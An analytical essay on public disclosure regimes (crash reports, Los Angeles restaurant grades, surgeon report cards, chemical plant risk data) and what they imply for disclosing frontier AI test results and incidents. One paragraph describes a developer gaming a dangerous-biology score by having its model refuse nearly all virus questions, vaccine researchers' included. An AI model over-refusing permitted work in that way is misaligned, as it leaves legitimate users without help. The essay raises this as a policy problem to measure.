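Even complete reports are easy to misread. In NHTSA's first release, which covered about ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver-assistance systems. But Tesla had far more cars with these systems on the road than most competitors, and its cars sent crash data back automatically, so it learned about crashes that another manufacturer might never have heard of. NHTSA also warns that the data can include several reports of the same crash.

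The number of crashes means little without the distance driven. If one company reports 50 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 10 in 2 million, the first has more crashes but a fifth of the crash rate. The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, although Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* says a planned rule may require it. Waymo already publishes its mileage voluntarily.

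AI incidents would need a similar adjustment, and it isn't obvious what should replace miles. A company could count users, tasks or hours of work by agents, and each would produce a different ranking. A company that monitors its agents closely will also find more incidents, so a ranking that ignores differences in monitoring would make the more careful company look worse.

The public can also learn very little from incident counts about disasters that haven't happened yet. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organization, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the cars would need about 3 / (1.09 × 10^-8), or 275 million, miles. Nobody has a comparable rate for catastrophes caused by AI, so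 a few years without one would be weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

A simple grade can change behavior even when most readers don't know how inspectors calculate it. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced restaurant window cards showing the latest hygiene inspection grade: A for at least 90 points out of 100, B for 80 to 89, and C for 70 to 79. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, sales and hospital admissions before and after the change, and used the rest of California as a control for the admissions.

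Inspection scores went up, and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Revenue rose about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by an estimated 20%, a larger drop than Jin and Leslie could explain by customers switching to cleaner restaurants. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

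In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader published a new analysis with better data that discredited the estimate for hospital admissions. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so admissions were likely to fall anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same drop. The rise in A grades is also hard to interpret, because an inspector who knows what a B will cost the owner may round an 89 up to 90.

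The remaining evidence suggests that public grades changed what owners and customers did, but it doesn't show that fewer people got sick. Anyone who measures the success of AI disclosure by how many companies publish a framework or improve their scores could likewise mistake a change in behavior for a reduction in harm.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

Public scores can also make behavior worse, even when they seem to work. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon. Edward Hannan and his colleagues reported that New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

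But surgeons can lower their death rate without operating any better. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, 80 with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.8 + 2 = 2.8, a rate of 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sicker patients, the expected rate falls to 1%. Adjusting for risk is supposed to remove the incentive to do this, but officials can adjust only for what is on the form, and a surgeon may notice frailty that isn't recorded there.

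Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using national data on elderly Medicare patients. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They studied heart-attack patients in general as well as those who had surgery, so the patients whom surgeons turned away stayed in the data.

Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals in the two states performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals. On balance, spending rose and health got worse, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, "at least in the short run".

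Other evidence is more favorable. Eric Peterson and his colleagues reported in 1998 that deaths after bypass surgery among New York's Medicare patients fell by 33% between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. The drop could still reflect surgeons' choice of patients, but the researchers found no sign that more patients were leaving the state for surgery, which is some evidence that surgeons weren't turning many away. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post on this research, concludes that report cards affect quality and the choice of patients only when the public can see them. If so, reporting AI test results only to officials might reduce gaming but also remove much of the pressure to improve.

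Refusing legitimate requests is the AI equivalent of turning away sick patients. If a government published how often each model helped with dangerous biology, a developer could improve its score by blocking nearly every question about viruses, including those from vaccine researchers. The government could discourage this by also publishing the share of legitimate requests that each model refused.

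### Which conditions hold for frontier models

These cases suggest that disclosure works only when there is a standard measure, someone checks it, readers can act on it, and companies lose something if they mislead readers or stay silent.

| | Standard measure | Who checks | Who can act | What a company or provider can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews | An outcome the company chose in advance | The FDA, using raw data | Doctors and patients | Permission to sell |
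| Trial results | A standard form | Mostly outside researchers | Doctors and researchers | Fines that nobody collects |
| Crash reports | A standard form without mileage | NHTSA, with help from police and cameras | Passengers and officials | Money, through fines |
| Restaurant grades | A score out of 100 | Inspectors who arrive unannounced | Diners | Customers |
| Surgeons' report cards | A death rate adjusted for risk | State officials | Patients with time to choose | Patients and reputation |
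| Frontier models | Common benchmarks, but with different settings | Independent testers, and sometimes governments | Customers and officials | Customers, or fines under some laws |

All four conditions hold fairly well for ordinary abilities, such as writing software. Independent testers run the same benchmarks on every model, and a customer who dislikes the results can switch. The conditions are much harder to meet for dangerous abilities and internal incidents, because companies choose many of the tests and outsiders can't repeat them.

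Inspections also cost money. Los Angeles County carried out about 75,000 restaurant inspections in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, and each one required a short visit by a person with a checklist. A government has far fewer frontier models to test, but testing each one requires scarce experts and computing power.

The people who read AI disclosures are often not the people at risk. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window can avoid food poisoning by eating elsewhere. But a company that buys an AI model gains little by switching if the main danger is that someone else will use the model to attack a hospital. Market pressure is therefore likely to be weaker for catastrophic risks than for bad food, and disclosure has to work more through officials, courts and voters.

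Readers may also want different things from a grade. Discussing grades for health insurers in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005), Leslie noted that some customers want low prices and others want the best care. He also warned that insurers might work toward the grade even if it measured the wrong things. A single safety grade for AI models would have both problems, since a bank and a biology lab worry about different failures, and developers might work toward a flawed grade.

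Government reviewers have much less power over AI than over drugs. A drug company submits its raw data because it can't sell the drug otherwise. US developers can decline a CAISI test, although they may fear the consequences. The FDA's record shows that publishing reviews doesn't stop companies from applying, but not whether a voluntary program would survive if it published its reviews too. Test results for a model can also be out of date in three months, whereas an approved pill stays the same for years.

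The comparison is weakest where publishing a finding could itself cause harm. A restaurant's C grade doesn't help anyone harm diners, and a rejection letter mostly threatens a company's share price. But a detailed report on how to get around a model's safeguards could help the next attacker. The precedent for this problem comes from more dangerous facilities.

Under a 1990 law, American chemical plants had to describe their worst possible accidents, including how far a toxic cloud could spread and how many people lived in its path. Neighbors and firefighters had good reason to want this information. The government planned to put it online, but the FBI warned that terrorists could use it to choose targets, and in 1999 Congress restricted access. People can still read the descriptions in federal reading rooms, where they can take notes but not make copies, generally for no more than ten plants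 a month. Information about how the plants prevent accidents stayed easier to get.

Limiting this information to reading rooms makes it hard to compile a national list of targets, but few people will travel to one to learn about a nearby plant. A plant may store the same chemical for decades, while an AI developer can sometimes block a reported attack on its model within weeks, so secrecy about the attack can usually end much sooner.
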